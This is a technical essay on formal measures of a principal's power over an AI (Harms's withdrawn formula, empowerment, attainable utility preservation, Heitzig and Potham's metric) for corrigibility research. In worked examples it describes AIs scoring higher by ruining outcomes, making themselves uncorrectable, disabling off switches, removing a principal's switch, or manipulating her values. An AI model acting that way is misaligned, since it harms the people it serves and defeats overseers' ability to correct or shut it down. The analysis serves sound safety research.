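The ruinous policy scores higher when the ruin is worse. If poisoned soil were worth −100, the ruinous policy would score 50.5 and obedience would still score 0.5. The ruinous policy also outscores obedience when there are more possible goals. With 1,000 equally likely value functions, each assigning 1 to its own favourite, 0 to the others' favourites and −1 to ruin, obedience scores 0.999 and the ruinous policy scores 1.998.

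The flaw also appears when the principal's orders are not perfectly clear. Suppose Queen Alice's servants have a poison that anyone would value at −100, and they give it to her whenever she orders what they can see she wants. They would poison her nine nights out of ten. The first term is 13.3, because when the order comes from her values and the servants respond to random ones, the two match a third of the time. The second term is −88.7, because when both come from the same random values, they match 90% of the time. Alice's local power is the difference, 102, compared with 56.7 for servants who always obey.

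The reason is that the principal's own satisfaction drops out of the calculation exactly when her order matches her values. If v and v′ are the same, the first term equals the second whatever the AI does, so the AI loses nothing by disappointing her. The formula then only subtracts the second term as judged by other values. It therefore rewards the AI for harming everyone whose values differ from hers, though not for harming her in particular. The simplest way to do this is to create a world that suits almost nobody, and Harms expects the AI to begin by making itself impossible to correct, since most people would hate that too.

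The factor for changed values doesn't prevent this, because the principal's values come before the outcome in Harms's one-step model. An AI that ruins the world after hearing her order therefore hasn't changed her values.

### Two repairs

If the AI could see the principal's values only through her order, it couldn't tell the two terms apart, and the ruinous policy would be unavailable. Harms points out that a designer can't just assume this in the formula. If the AI picks its policy using a model in which it can't read her values, but it can read them in the real world, nobody knows what the policy will do. The AI has to learn to ignore her values even when it can see them.

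He considers two changes to the formula. The first drops the subtracted term:

power′(x) = E[v(d)].

In the garden example, obedience now scores 1 and ruin 0. But the subtracted term had ensured that an AI got no credit if it ignored its principal's orders, because the outcome would be the same in both terms and would cancel. Suppose the AI could ignore the order and accumulate money, and that this is worth 0.9 whether the principal wants a garden or a playground. As long as her orders are clear, obedience scores higher, at 1 to 0.9. If they are so unclear that following them gives her the wrong thing one time in five, obedience scores 0.8 and the AI chooses the money. Under the original formula, obedience would have scored 0.3 and the money 0.

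Harms foresaw this. If gathering resources serves most values, an AI with an unclear order may gather them until the principal clarifies. It would still have some reason to help her speak clearly, since a clear order is worth 1. One reader thought the repair acceptable as long as Q contained only the short-term goals a real principal might have, but the repair then depends on how Q is chosen.

Harms's other repair keeps the subtraction and adds a third set of values, v\*, also drawn from Q:

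power\*(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d\*)].

Here d\* is the outcome when the order comes from v′ and the world responds as though her values were v\*. The order and the apparent values now agree no more often in the second term than in the first, so the AI can't use agreement to tell which term it is in. Obedience still scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the ruinous policy, the first term is still 0. In the second term, the AI poisons the soil half the time and follows the order from v′ the other half, which gives 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The ruinous policy therefore scores 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, which is lower than obedience.

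Obedience scores only slightly higher than ruin when there are many possible goals. With 1,000 goals, obedience scores 0.999 and ruin 0.998. The calculation pairs an order with randomly chosen values, and the two match only one time in a thousand, so what the AI does when they match has almost no effect on the score. In real use they match nearly every time. Any other term in the AI's objective that contributed slightly more than 0.001 could therefore outweigh the difference between building the garden and poisoning it. The first repair has the same weakness.

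The minus sign still rewards the AI for harming other values, the problem Harms noticed in 2024. Suppose the principal asks for a garden. The AI could build it and also demolish every playground in town. That outcome is worth 1 to someone who wants gardens and −1 to someone who wants playgrounds. If she asks for a playground instead, the AI builds it and demolishes every garden.

| What the AI does | Original formula | Subtracted term dropped | Third set of values added |
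|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the plot when order and values agree | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Obeys and destroys what the other values favour | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The result in the last row doesn't depend on the AI reading the principal's mind, so hiding her values from it wouldn't prevent that result. The AI would even accept a worse outcome for her to get a higher score. If building the garden and demolishing the playgrounds left her with a scruffy garden worth only 0.4, the policy would score 0.7 under the formula with the third set of values, while just building her a good garden would score 0.5. In effect, this formula rewards the AI for how much better the outcome is for the principal's stated values than for the average of all possible values, so making the outcome worse for the average raises the score as much as making it better for her by the same amount.

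Dropping the subtracted term removes that incentive, but the first and third rows then both score 1, so the AI is indifferent between them. The score gives the AI no reason to spare the playgrounds unless the principal would mind.

A reader who reviewed Harms's essays after the flaw became known expected that some repair would work, and sketched two. The first halves the subtracted term. In the example with the garden and the playground, obedience then scores 0.75 and ruin scores 0.5. But with four possible goals instead of two, ruin scores 1.0 and obedience 0.875, so the repair fails as soon as the example becomes slightly more realistic. The second subtracts either the result of acting on other values or the result of doing nothing, whichever is higher, presumably to stop the AI from pushing the baseline below what would happen if the principal stayed silent. But the AI also decides what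 happens when she stays silent, and it can ruin the plot then too.

These failures all occur because every version with a minus sign subtracts something the AI can influence, so the AI can improve its score by lowering the subtracted value. A baseline the AI couldn't control would avoid this problem. The null policy in the definition of empowerment is such a baseline, since its value is the same whatever policy the AI chooses. Harms needed the inner subtraction to give a principal without any influence a score of 0, but he found no version of it that the AI couldn't affect.

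### After the withdrawal

Harms has abandoned the formula, keeping it only as a warning. *0. CAST* now carries a note that his attempt at a formalism "failed catastrophically". He still thinks corrigibility should be an AI's only top-level goal, and his argument for that never relied on the formula. He advises others to be extremely careful about putting a minus sign in front of anything that represents human values, even imaginary ones.

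Harms had said from the start that the measure was certainly wrong in places, and had listed several faults, but ruining the world wasn't among them. As far as he knows, none of the researchers who read the essays noticed this mistake either, though he says that few people checked the mathematics and that none of his colleagues examined it seriously. He found it more than a year later, when someone asked him to work through a toy problem. The garden example has only two value functions and three outcomes, and the calculation is short.

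One way to avoid the minus sign is to leave values out and measure only how far a choice changes what happens. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures an advice-giving AI's power this way, by how far its advice can push events from the course they would take if the person acted alone. The paper concedes that such a measure does not distinguish the capacity to derail someone from the capacity to help her. That is acceptable for measuring a threat, and the paper uses a quantity that does depend on values for the human's side. The value-free measure would be much less suitable for the principal's influence, because swapped buttons change the outcome as much as working ones do.

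The paper's baseline is how a person acts without the AI, which anyone can in principle observe on the day the AI arrives. But the measure keeps using that comparison indefinitely, and people's unaided skills decline when they stop practising them. Empowerment in Harms's sense avoids this problem by using a world in which the AI never acted as the baseline, but nobody can observe that world.

Harms now manages a fund for research on corrigibility, and *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) lists formal models and impossibility results among the work it will pay for. The first round drew over 100 applications, but in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* he reports that almost nobody proposed formalizing corrigibility mathematically. He expects formulas to be of limited use in building AI systems with current methods, but considers them extremely valuable for testing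 whether an intuition holds up. His own formula illustrates this, since trying to write "her choices should matter" as an equation showed that the phrase leaves out something important about what should happen when they do.

One of the eight grants will fund a direct attempt at a new formalism. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Xuanyi Wang, a philosophy graduate in Beijing, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist at Princeton, will receive $20,000 for eight weeks' work. They plan to define corrigibility in terms of observable things, using system prompts, records of corrections and written rubrics as stand-ins for what the principal wants. They will then try to prove that an AI that meets the definition can be shut down and follows instructions safely, and to check the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Harms says he is unsure whether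 they can make progress.

A proof checker such as Lean would have caught his own error, because his claim that an AI maximizing power would obey its principal does not follow from the definition. In the case of the garden and the demolished playgrounds, the AI does obey, so a theorem about obedience could be proved, but someone would still have to think to ask what else the AI had done.

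## Measuring the range of goals the principal can attain

Harms's formula subtracts one expected outcome from another, which lets the AI raise its score by ruining the world. Other researchers have measured power as a range of options. Channel-capacity empowerment counts the outcomes a person could bring about, and Heitzig and Potham's metric counts the goals she could attain. Designers sometimes propose attainable utility preservation for the same purpose, but it measures the AI's options rather than the person's.

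### Channel-capacity empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a quantity that an animal or a robot could use to judge which situations are good for it, whatever its task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Othello players similarly try to keep many legal moves available. But counting actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same effect and one action may have several possible effects.

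Their solution treats the world as a communication channel that carries an agent's actions to its own senses. Let A be the sequence of actions the agent takes over the next n steps, and S what it perceives at the end. Its empowerment is

max I(A ; S),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on A. As in Turner's formula, I is the mutual information, which here equals the uncertainty about S minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows A.

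Suppose the agent can bring about any one of k outcomes for certain. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. Before the action is known, the uncertainty is greatest when all k outcomes are equally likely, and it is then log₂ k bits. Empowerment is therefore 1 bit for two outcomes and 3 bits for eight, even if a hundred actions lead to those eight. It is 0 if the agent's actions don't affect the outcome. Noise lowers it sharply, so two buttons that each produce the intended result 70% of the time, and the other result otherwise, give only 0.12 bits.

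Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring squares can reach 221 squares in 10 steps and 841 in 20, so doubling the horizon adds only about 2 bits of empowerment. But *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), a later paper by the same three researchers, points out that empowerment jumps when the horizon grows long enough to include something unusual, such as an object the agent can move.

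Empowerment is a maximum over everything the agent could do, however unlikely. An agent that maximizes its own empowerment may therefore prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff because it could jump, although it never would. Empowerment also counts only effects that the agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, a neurosurgeon sees that you can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. An AI that maximized a principal's empowerment in this sense would have no reason to protect anything she couldn't observe. Many later versions, including the one Heitzig and Potham discuss, avoid this by using the state of the world instead of the agent's perceptions.

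*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes that robots should try to increase the empowerment of the people around them. In one of the paper's simulations, a laser blocks a person's path but can't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximized her empowerment would stand there and let her pass. It would also avoid standing right next to her, where it would get in her way.

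They also measure how much information the person's actions can carry to the robot's sensors, which they call human-to-robot transfer empowerment. This measure is closer to correction power. In another simulation, the robot stops whenever the person comes within a fixed distance. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around her at about that distance, because her next movement determines whether the robot stops. The robot's own empowerment starts to fall there, since two agents can't both have full control over where the robot goes.

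A robot can raise transfer empowerment further by responding consistently to what the person does, but the calculation doesn't depend on which response goes with which action. Salge and Polani expect people to learn the robot's responses and use them as a simple command language. But even before the person has learned them, a robot that goes when she signals "stop" and stops when she signals "go" scores as well as one that obeys both signals, and Turner's measure of correction power had the same fault.

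To calculate a person's empowerment, the robot needs a model of what she can do, what she can perceive and what will follow from her actions. It also needs a time horizon, which Salge and Polani regard as a critical limitation. They compare the problem to environmental law, which restricts what people can do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would count the restriction but not the damage it prevents.

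### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), addresses a different problem. Designers often give an AI the wrong reward function and expect to correct it later, but by then the AI may have broken something it would need under the right one. The method therefore penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

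The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_n, which need not include the right one. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the AI would collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as it could. Writing ∅ for doing nothing for one step, the penalty for an action is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The AI then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

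Here R is the reward for the AI's task, λ is the weight on the penalty, and the scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), which measures the AI's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing.

Suppose a factory robot could save time by driving through an expensive machine. If it waits, it could attain 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals. If it breaks the machine, it could attain 10, 2 and 0. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 6 = 12, and the scale is 24. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, breaking the machine reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 12/24 = 0.335, so the robot drives around the machine unless the shortcut adds more reward than that. The auxiliary goals don't have to be about machines. In small gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects.

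Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids a problem that arises when the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted. If a robot is assigned to rescue a vase that would otherwise break on a conveyor belt, the rescued vase counts as a change from this baseline for as long as it stays intact. In the experiments, AIs with this baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break.

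The absolute value in the formula penalizes increases in what the AI could attain as well as decreases, which matters for shutdown. An AI that has been switched off can't attain anything, so if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, hiding from the designers increases what the AI could attain. A penalty on decreases alone would let it hide. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the AI shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch, which it must do to reach its goal. The AI left the switch alone under the full method but disabled it under a variant that penalized only decreases.

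A version that compared only single steps also disabled the switch. After one idle step, the AI could still disable the switch at the next, so waiting barely reduced the reward it could attain. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the AI stays on, with each step's reward worth 0.996 times the previous one's. Disabling the switch at once then incurs a penalty of only 1, while a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. The full method makes that comparison by simulating the AI doing nothing for several more steps.

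This is encouraging because the AI accepts shutdown without any model of what people want. But every Q_i describes what the AI could attain, as Heitzig and Potham object, and the formula doesn't include the principal's options. The penalty worked in the test because shutdown was about to happen. Suppose instead that the switch is in the AI's way and nobody is about to press it. Knocking it over hardly changes what the AI could attain, so the penalty is close to 0, even though the principal can no longer stop the AI.

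### Heitzig and Potham's metric

The metric that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 keeps the idea of attainable goals but applies it to people. A goal is a set of states in which a person has what she wants. Her capability for a goal g in state s is

- 1 if s satisfies g;
- 0 if everything has ended without satisfying g;
- otherwise γ × E[C_g(s′)], where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

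The average uses the AI's policy, a model of how the person would act if g were her goal, and a model of how other people would act given the goals they might have. C_g(s) is therefore the probability that she attains g, discounted for delay. If γ is 0.99 and she has an 80% chance of attaining a goal in exactly three steps, her capability is 0.8 × 0.99³, or about 0.78.

Axioms only partly determine this definition of capability. For example, a goal that the principal can't reach must have a capability of 0, and a better chance of a more favourable next state must raise the capability. These requirements still allow one increasing function to transform capabilities before averaging and another to transform the average. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest pair of functions, which they call a pragmatic choice.

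They derive more of the formula for individual power, which combines a person's capabilities for all her possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ, with ζ > 1.

Seven axioms force this form, apart from the unit and the exact value of ζ.

| What the axioms require | What follows |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which capability. More capability for any goal means more power, and power changes continuously. Goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect which situation gives more power. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. | Power depends on a sum of terms f(C), one for each goal |
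| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | f curves upwards |
| Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power | f(C) is proportional to C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power over two unrelated matters adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

The delay axiom leads to a power function because discounting multiplies every capability by the same number. When each capability C enters the sum as C^ζ, discounting multiplies the whole sum by a constant, so it can't change which of two situations ranks higher. A logarithm of each capability would also preserve the ranking, but it is undefined for a goal that the person can't reach at all.

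The outer logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If the principal can choose any of 4 dinners and, independently, any of 8 films, she can attain 32 combinations. That gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits, the sum of 2 bits for dinner and 3 for the film.

Now take ζ = 2 and ignore discounting. If the principal can choose either of two outcomes for certain, her capability for each is 1 and her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she instead has two buttons that each toss a coin to decide between the same two outcomes, she gets the outcome she wants half the time, so her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If each coin decides between its own two outcomes, there are four outcomes, each with a capability of ½, and her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a 2025 paper by the same pair, describes a choice between two coin tosses in this last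 way.

These figures count only goals about the outcome. The framework also requires every state, including the present one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. A goal that the present state satisfies has capability 1, so the sum is always at least 1 and power can't fall below 0.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs has log₂ k bits of power. If all k outcomes are equally likely whatever she does, her power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k only when ζ = 2. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power and the person having none.

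### One decision under all three

Every evening, a kitchen machine makes the principal either tea or coffee. She chooses by pressing one of two buttons on a panel, but because of a loose wire, she gets the drink she chose only 70% of the time. The AI can override the machine but doesn't plan to. It has to decide what to do about the panel. In the table below, "tea" and "coffee" are the principal's only possible goals and also the AI's auxiliary goals, ζ is 2, and there is no discounting.

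| What the AI does | Principal's empowerment | AI's penalty | Principal's power in Heitzig and Potham's metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the panel alone | 0.12 bits | 0 | −0.03 bits |
| Repairs it | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Repairs it but secretly swaps the buttons | 1 bit | 0 | No finite value |
| Disconnects it, so that she always gets tea | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| Repairs it and gives up its own override | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |

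Attainable utility preservation penalizes only the action that gives the principal sole control. As long as the AI can override the machine, it can serve either drink regardless of what it does to the panel. Once it gives up the override, the drink depends on the principal's choice. If she is equally likely to want either, the AI's attainable utility for each goal falls from 1 to 0.5, a total change of 1.

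Empowerment is the same for working and swapped buttons, but Heitzig and Potham's metric distinguishes them because it uses a model of which button she would press. If she doesn't know about the swap, she always gets the wrong drink. Both capabilities are then 0, and the logarithm of 0 isn't finite. Adding a goal that the present state already satisfies would bring the score to 0, which is still the lowest of the five.

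But the metric also ranks disconnecting the panel above leaving it alone. At 70% reliability, the sum is 2 × 0.49 = 0.98, slightly less than the 1 she gets from tea every night. With two options and ζ = 2, her control has to be at least 71% reliable to score higher than no control.

The axiom about moving capability to the more attainable goal causes this problem. It ranks tea every night above a coin toss between tea and coffee, although she has no influence in either case, so tea every night must also rank above control that is only slightly better than a coin toss. A designer can reduce the problem by choosing a smaller ζ, since the threshold is 53% when ζ is 1.1, but it remains for any ζ above 1. Having more options also lowers the threshold, which falls to 32% with ten drinks and ζ = 2.

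The same arithmetic applies to an off switch if the two goals are "AI on" and "AI off". If the principal often presses the wrong button, an AI could raise her measured power by removing the switch. Helping her press the right button would raise it more, but the AI may not have that option.

Heitzig and Potham prove that the principal's power, as measured by their metric, is at least as great as her empowerment if each outcome is its own goal, she is fully rational and ζ is 1. If ζ is above 1 instead, her power is at least as great as a version of empowerment that subtracts ζ − 1 bits for every bit of uncertainty her action leaves about the outcome. The relation fails once she makes mistakes, because they don't affect her empowerment. If the machine worked perfectly and she pressed the wrong button 30% of the time, her empowerment would be 1 bit, but her power would be −0.03.

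### Mistakes and the size of a menu

Modelling mistakes gives the AI a reason to limit how many options it offers. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person chooses among k options with a Boltzmann policy, which makes better options more likely without ruling out worse ones. Each option leads to a different final state, and each final state is a possible goal. She is e^β times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other option, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. Her power is then greatest when

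k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

If the principal is 21 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other particular option, and ζ is 2, the formula gives a menu of 20 options.

| Options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power (bits) | Her empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.5% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 84.0% | 1.82 | 2.32 |
| 20 | 52.5% | 2.46 | 4.32 |
| 100 | 17.5% | 1.61 | 6.64 |
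| 1,000 | 2.1% | −1.24 | 9.97 |

An AI that maximized her empowerment would keep adding options, while one that used the newer metric would stop at about 20. This is an improvement, but she would still pick the wrong option almost half the time. In general, a fairly reliable person's chance of picking the right option from the best menu is about (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half when ζ is 2. If a wrong choice would have serious consequences, a designer might want a much higher ζ. Raising it to 10 would cut this menu to two options, from which she would choose correctly 95.5% of the time. The argument for ζ = 2 was based on symmetry and didn't account for how many mistakes people will accept.

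The example also assumes that a person is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, but people may confuse two similar options much more often than two different ones. They can also search or sort a long list. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting β vary between situations, which would give the AI a reason to bring about situations in which people choose more accurately.

### Beliefs and binding commitments

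A principal can also fail to get what she wants because she doesn't know what the AI will do. Suppose the AI will bring tea if she presses the left button and coffee if she presses the right one. She knows the buttons order different drinks, but not which is which. Even if she is perfectly rational, she gets the drink she wants only half the time, so her power is −1 bit. If the AI labels the buttons and binds itself to follow the labels, her power rises to 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the link between buttons and drinks hasn't changed.

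Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result. They let the AI commit at the start to any deterministic policy. They assume there is one person, who is perfectly rational, thinks the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and has the same possible goals whether or not the AI commits. An AI that fully maximizes the long-term version of the metric then does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway. Its behavior doesn't change, but the person can now plan around a correct belief about it.

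In practice, an AI can't explain every detail of a complicated policy. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI that has a fixed number of buttons and can label each with one of its policies. It should choose the set of policies that best covers the goals the principal might have. Finding the best set may be infeasible, so they suggest sorting the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons, finding a good policy for each group, and repeating until the groups stop changing.

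The 2025 paper created the incentive more crudely, by modelling people as expecting the worst action the AI hadn't ruled out. Each action the AI ruled out could therefore only raise their estimate of what they could achieve. The paper says it makes this assumption to create the incentive, not for realism. The later proof needs only that people consider every remaining action possible.

However, commitments can reduce the principal's power to correct the AI. If an AI binds itself permanently to one policy, nothing the principal does can change that policy, so its policy-modification corrigibility is 0. This isn't a loss under the theorem, which excludes goals that depend on whether the AI has committed itself, such as being able to change its policy later. The committed policy will include obeying the principal's future orders only if obedience already maximized the principal's power according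 to the AI's model. A designer who wants commitments to be correctable would have to prevent the AI from making any that the principal can't revoke.

### Assumptions behind the metric

All these results assume that the AI's model of the world is correct. If the wire to an emergency stop has come loose but the AI believes the stop still works, it counts the stop among the principal's options and sees no reason to repair the wire.

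They also assume a correct model of how people behave, one that predicts what a person would do under each goal she might have. Suppose the principal in the menu example is really only 5 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other one. She would do best with 4 options, which would give her 0.64 bits of power. The AI still offers her 20, from which she picks correctly 21% of the time. It calculates that this gives her 2.46 bits, but her actual power is −0.20 bits.

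In Heitzig and Potham's framework, people respond to what the AI has already done but can't observe its policy. This lets the AI work out how people will behave before it chooses its own policy. This assumption would be a poor description of a principal who had read the AI's source code or tested many copies of it.

Finally, the framework assumes a finite number of states and no loops, meaning no way to return to an earlier state. A person's capabilities depend on what the AI will do later, and what the AI does depends on her later capabilities. The AI can calculate both by working backwards from the possible endings, provided there are no loops. Otherwise, the two can depend on each other at the same state, and there may be more than one consistent answer. Two of the paper's examples, on asking for confirmation and on off buttons, do contain loops, and the paper solves each separately. A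 designer can remove loops by including the date or the full history in each state, but the number of states then grows very quickly. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for models too large for exact calculation to a later paper.

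## Choosing the principal's possible goals

Most measures of power are based on how well the principal could attain goals she might have, so someone has to decide which goals to include and how to weight them. Even channel-capacity empowerment, which doesn't mention goals, depends on which outcomes count as different. These choices can determine whether an AI prioritizes protecting its own off switch or the principal's control over something trivial, such as her wallpaper.

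### What the AI believes she wants

Harms's formula compares the result of acting on the principal's values with the result of acting on other values drawn from the goal distribution Q. He considered using the AI's actual beliefs about her as Q, and rejected the idea. The two-button example shows why. Suppose the AI thinks she wants it to continue with probability p, and that she gets a value of 1 if it does what she wants and 0 otherwise. When the buttons work, the first term is 1. The second is the probability that two sets of values drawn from the AI's beliefs agree, which is p² + (1 − p)². Her power is therefore

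1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

The formula gives 0.5 if the AI has no idea what the principal wants, 0.18 if it is 90% sure, and 0 if it is certain. The buttons work equally well in all three cases, but when only one set of values is possible, there is nothing to compare her choice with.

An AI that maximized this quantity would gain by making the principal's wishes less predictable. If it is 90% sure which of two things she wants and can unsettle her until she is equally likely to want either, her measured power rises from 0.18 to 0.5. If it could carry out any of ten orders and made her equally likely to want each, her measured power would be 0.9. When her power is negative, as it is with swapped buttons, the incentive reverses and the AI gains by making her more predictable. Harms writes that designing an AI to make people's values more random is "a really bad idea".

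If the AI updates Q whenever its beliefs change, it also has a reason not to find out what the principal wants, because her power is 0.5 while it is unsure and falls to 0 as soon as she tells it.

### Fixing the distribution in advance

Harms therefore fixes Q before the AI acts. The AI can't alter the weights by changing the principal's mind or by avoiding evidence about it, so both incentives disappear. His separate factor for changed values is still needed. He can't give every value function the same weight, because there are usually infinitely many, so he gives more weight to simpler ones, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

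One standard way to weight the principal's possible goals is to halve a goal's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. If "garden" takes 4 bits and "playground" takes 7, the garden has eight times the weight of the playground. But description lengths depend on the language, and a language that swapped these two would reverse the ratio. An AI that could preserve only one of the two possibilities might therefore choose differently depending on a programmer's choice of notation. The lengths in two languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them, but a difference of only 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

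Simple goals also aren't necessarily ones a human would have. "As many paperclips as possible" is much shorter than a description of the childhood a particular mother wants for her daughter, so the AI would put more weight on her ability to fill the world with paperclips than on her ability to give her daughter that childhood.

Any distribution fixed in advance also requires the AI to ignore evidence about what the principal will want. Suppose a kitchen machine has room for only one of two menus, one with three vegetarian dishes and one with four meat dishes. If all seven dishes have equal weight, the AI keeps the meat menu, even if the principal has been a vegetarian for thirty years. Harms found a similar problem when he extended his formula over time. The AI treats the principal's future wishes as arbitrary, whatever it knows about her, so it might refuse to use resources in case she later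 wants them for something else.

Heitzig and Potham accept this drawback deliberately, arguing that people's goals change and that behaviour doesn't reveal them unambiguously. Someone who loses at chess may be a poor player, or may be letting a child win. In their 2025 paper, they have the AI assume that goals might change at any time and draw them independently with equal probability, because they want it to be "rather corrigible". Such an AI never becomes sure what its principal wants, so it always has a reason to leave her options open.

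### Counting every goal equally

Suppose the principal can paint her wall any of four colours and can switch her AI on or off. If every outcome is a goal and all goals count equally, the choice of colour is worth 2 bits and the switch is worth 1. An AI that could preserve only one of them would preserve the choice of colour.

This also happens with measures that aren't in bits. Suppose each of the eight combinations of colour and switch is equally likely to be the principal's favourite, which is worth 1 to her, while the others are worth 0. Under Harms's formula, her power is 0.375 if she can choose the colour but the AI always stays on, and 0.125 if she can use the switch but the wall is always white. In Heitzig and Potham's model of an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, each working button adds 1 bit, so the ability to destroy a dangerous AI counts as much as a choice between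 two paints.

These figures also depend on how the designer divides up the outcomes. If the paint catalogue lists 1,024 shades, the choice of colour is worth 10 bits. If the designer distinguishes only warm colours from cool ones, it is worth 1 bit, the same as the switch. If "off" becomes seven outcomes, one for each day of the week on which the AI might restart, the switch is worth 3 bits, more than the original four colours. Overlapping goals can also raise the score. Adding "a warm colour" and "a cool colour" to the list of four raises it from 2 bits to 2.58, although the principal can't do anything new. Heitzig and Potham's axioms don't prevent this, because they treat all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the result and leaves room for manipulation.

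In an appendix, they suggest instead making every possible state in the AI's world model a goal. Nobody then has to list the goals, and the calculation is faster because it no longer sums over them separately. But the result depends on how finely the world model divides the world. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham had decided against using single states as goals, partly because such goals behave badly when the model becomes more detailed.

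Suppose the model also records the weather on the day the painter finishes, and that four kinds of weather are equally likely. There are now sixteen outcomes instead of four. The principal can choose the colour but not the weather, so her capability for each outcome is ¼. With ζ = 2, and leaving out the present state, the sum is 16 × 1/16 = 1, so her power over the wall falls from 2 bits to 0.

If the model includes the weather no matter what the AI does, every option loses the same 2 bits and the AI's decision doesn't change. But a learned model will probably describe some situations in more detail than others. The AI would then tend to avoid situations where its model includes many things the principal can't control, even if she had just as much control over everything else.

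There doesn't seem to be a neutral way to divide outcomes. The off switch should outweigh the paint because it matters more, but we can't establish that by counting. A designer who wants the AI to treat the switch as more important has to build that judgement into the formula.

### Averages and guarantees

Another option is to avoid weights and require that the AI doesn't make any of the goals harder to attain. Turner proposed a condition of this kind in 2020 and called it *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if, for every goal g in the set,

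V_g(on) ≥ V_g(off).

V_g(on) is the value, measured by g, that the principal would get if she switched the AI on and then pursued g as well as she could. V_g(off) is the value she would get if she left the AI off and did the same. Her behaviour changes with g, but the AI's policy is fixed, so the AI can respond to her goal only by responding to her actions.

Turner illustrates this with a small game. Without the AI, a person can choose either of two outcomes. With the AI on, a third outcome becomes possible, but the AI chooses. Whichever outcome it picks, it obstructs someone who prefers an original outcome the AI didn't pick, because she could have chosen that outcome without the AI. If the AI instead made the third outcome available and let the person choose, it wouldn't obstruct anyone.

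A guarantee of this kind can fail even when the average rises. Suppose the principal has a 0.4 chance of attaining each of two goals without the AI. The table shows three ways the AI might affect those chances and gives Heitzig and Potham's measure for each, calculated with ζ = 2 and no discounting.

| Chances of attaining the two goals | Average | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Non-obstructive? |
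|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 (AI off) | 0.4 | −1.64 bits | – |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.29 bits | No |
| 0.6 and 0.05 | 0.325 | −1.46 bits | No |
| 0.45 and 0.4 | 0.425 | −1.46 bits | Yes |

The first change raises the average but leaves a principal who has the second goal with a quarter of her original chance of achieving it. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows even more such changes than the average does, because it gives more weight to goals that are already more attainable. It gives the last two rows the same score, although one lowers the average and makes one goal almost unattainable, while the other makes no goal less attainable.

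A guarantee that no goal becomes harder to attain also makes the choice of weights unnecessary, because no weighted average can then fall. Listing the same goal more than once makes no difference either. But the designer still has to choose the set of goals, and every new goal makes the condition harder to meet. An AI that always paints the wall crimson when asked for red may pass if the goal is "red" but fail if "scarlet" is also on the list. Every AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever switches on an AI, and any irreversible action makes some goal impossible. Turner excludes goals that are merely silly. A designer might also exclude goals on purpose, and Turner imagines an AI that helps with or tolerates every goal except torture.

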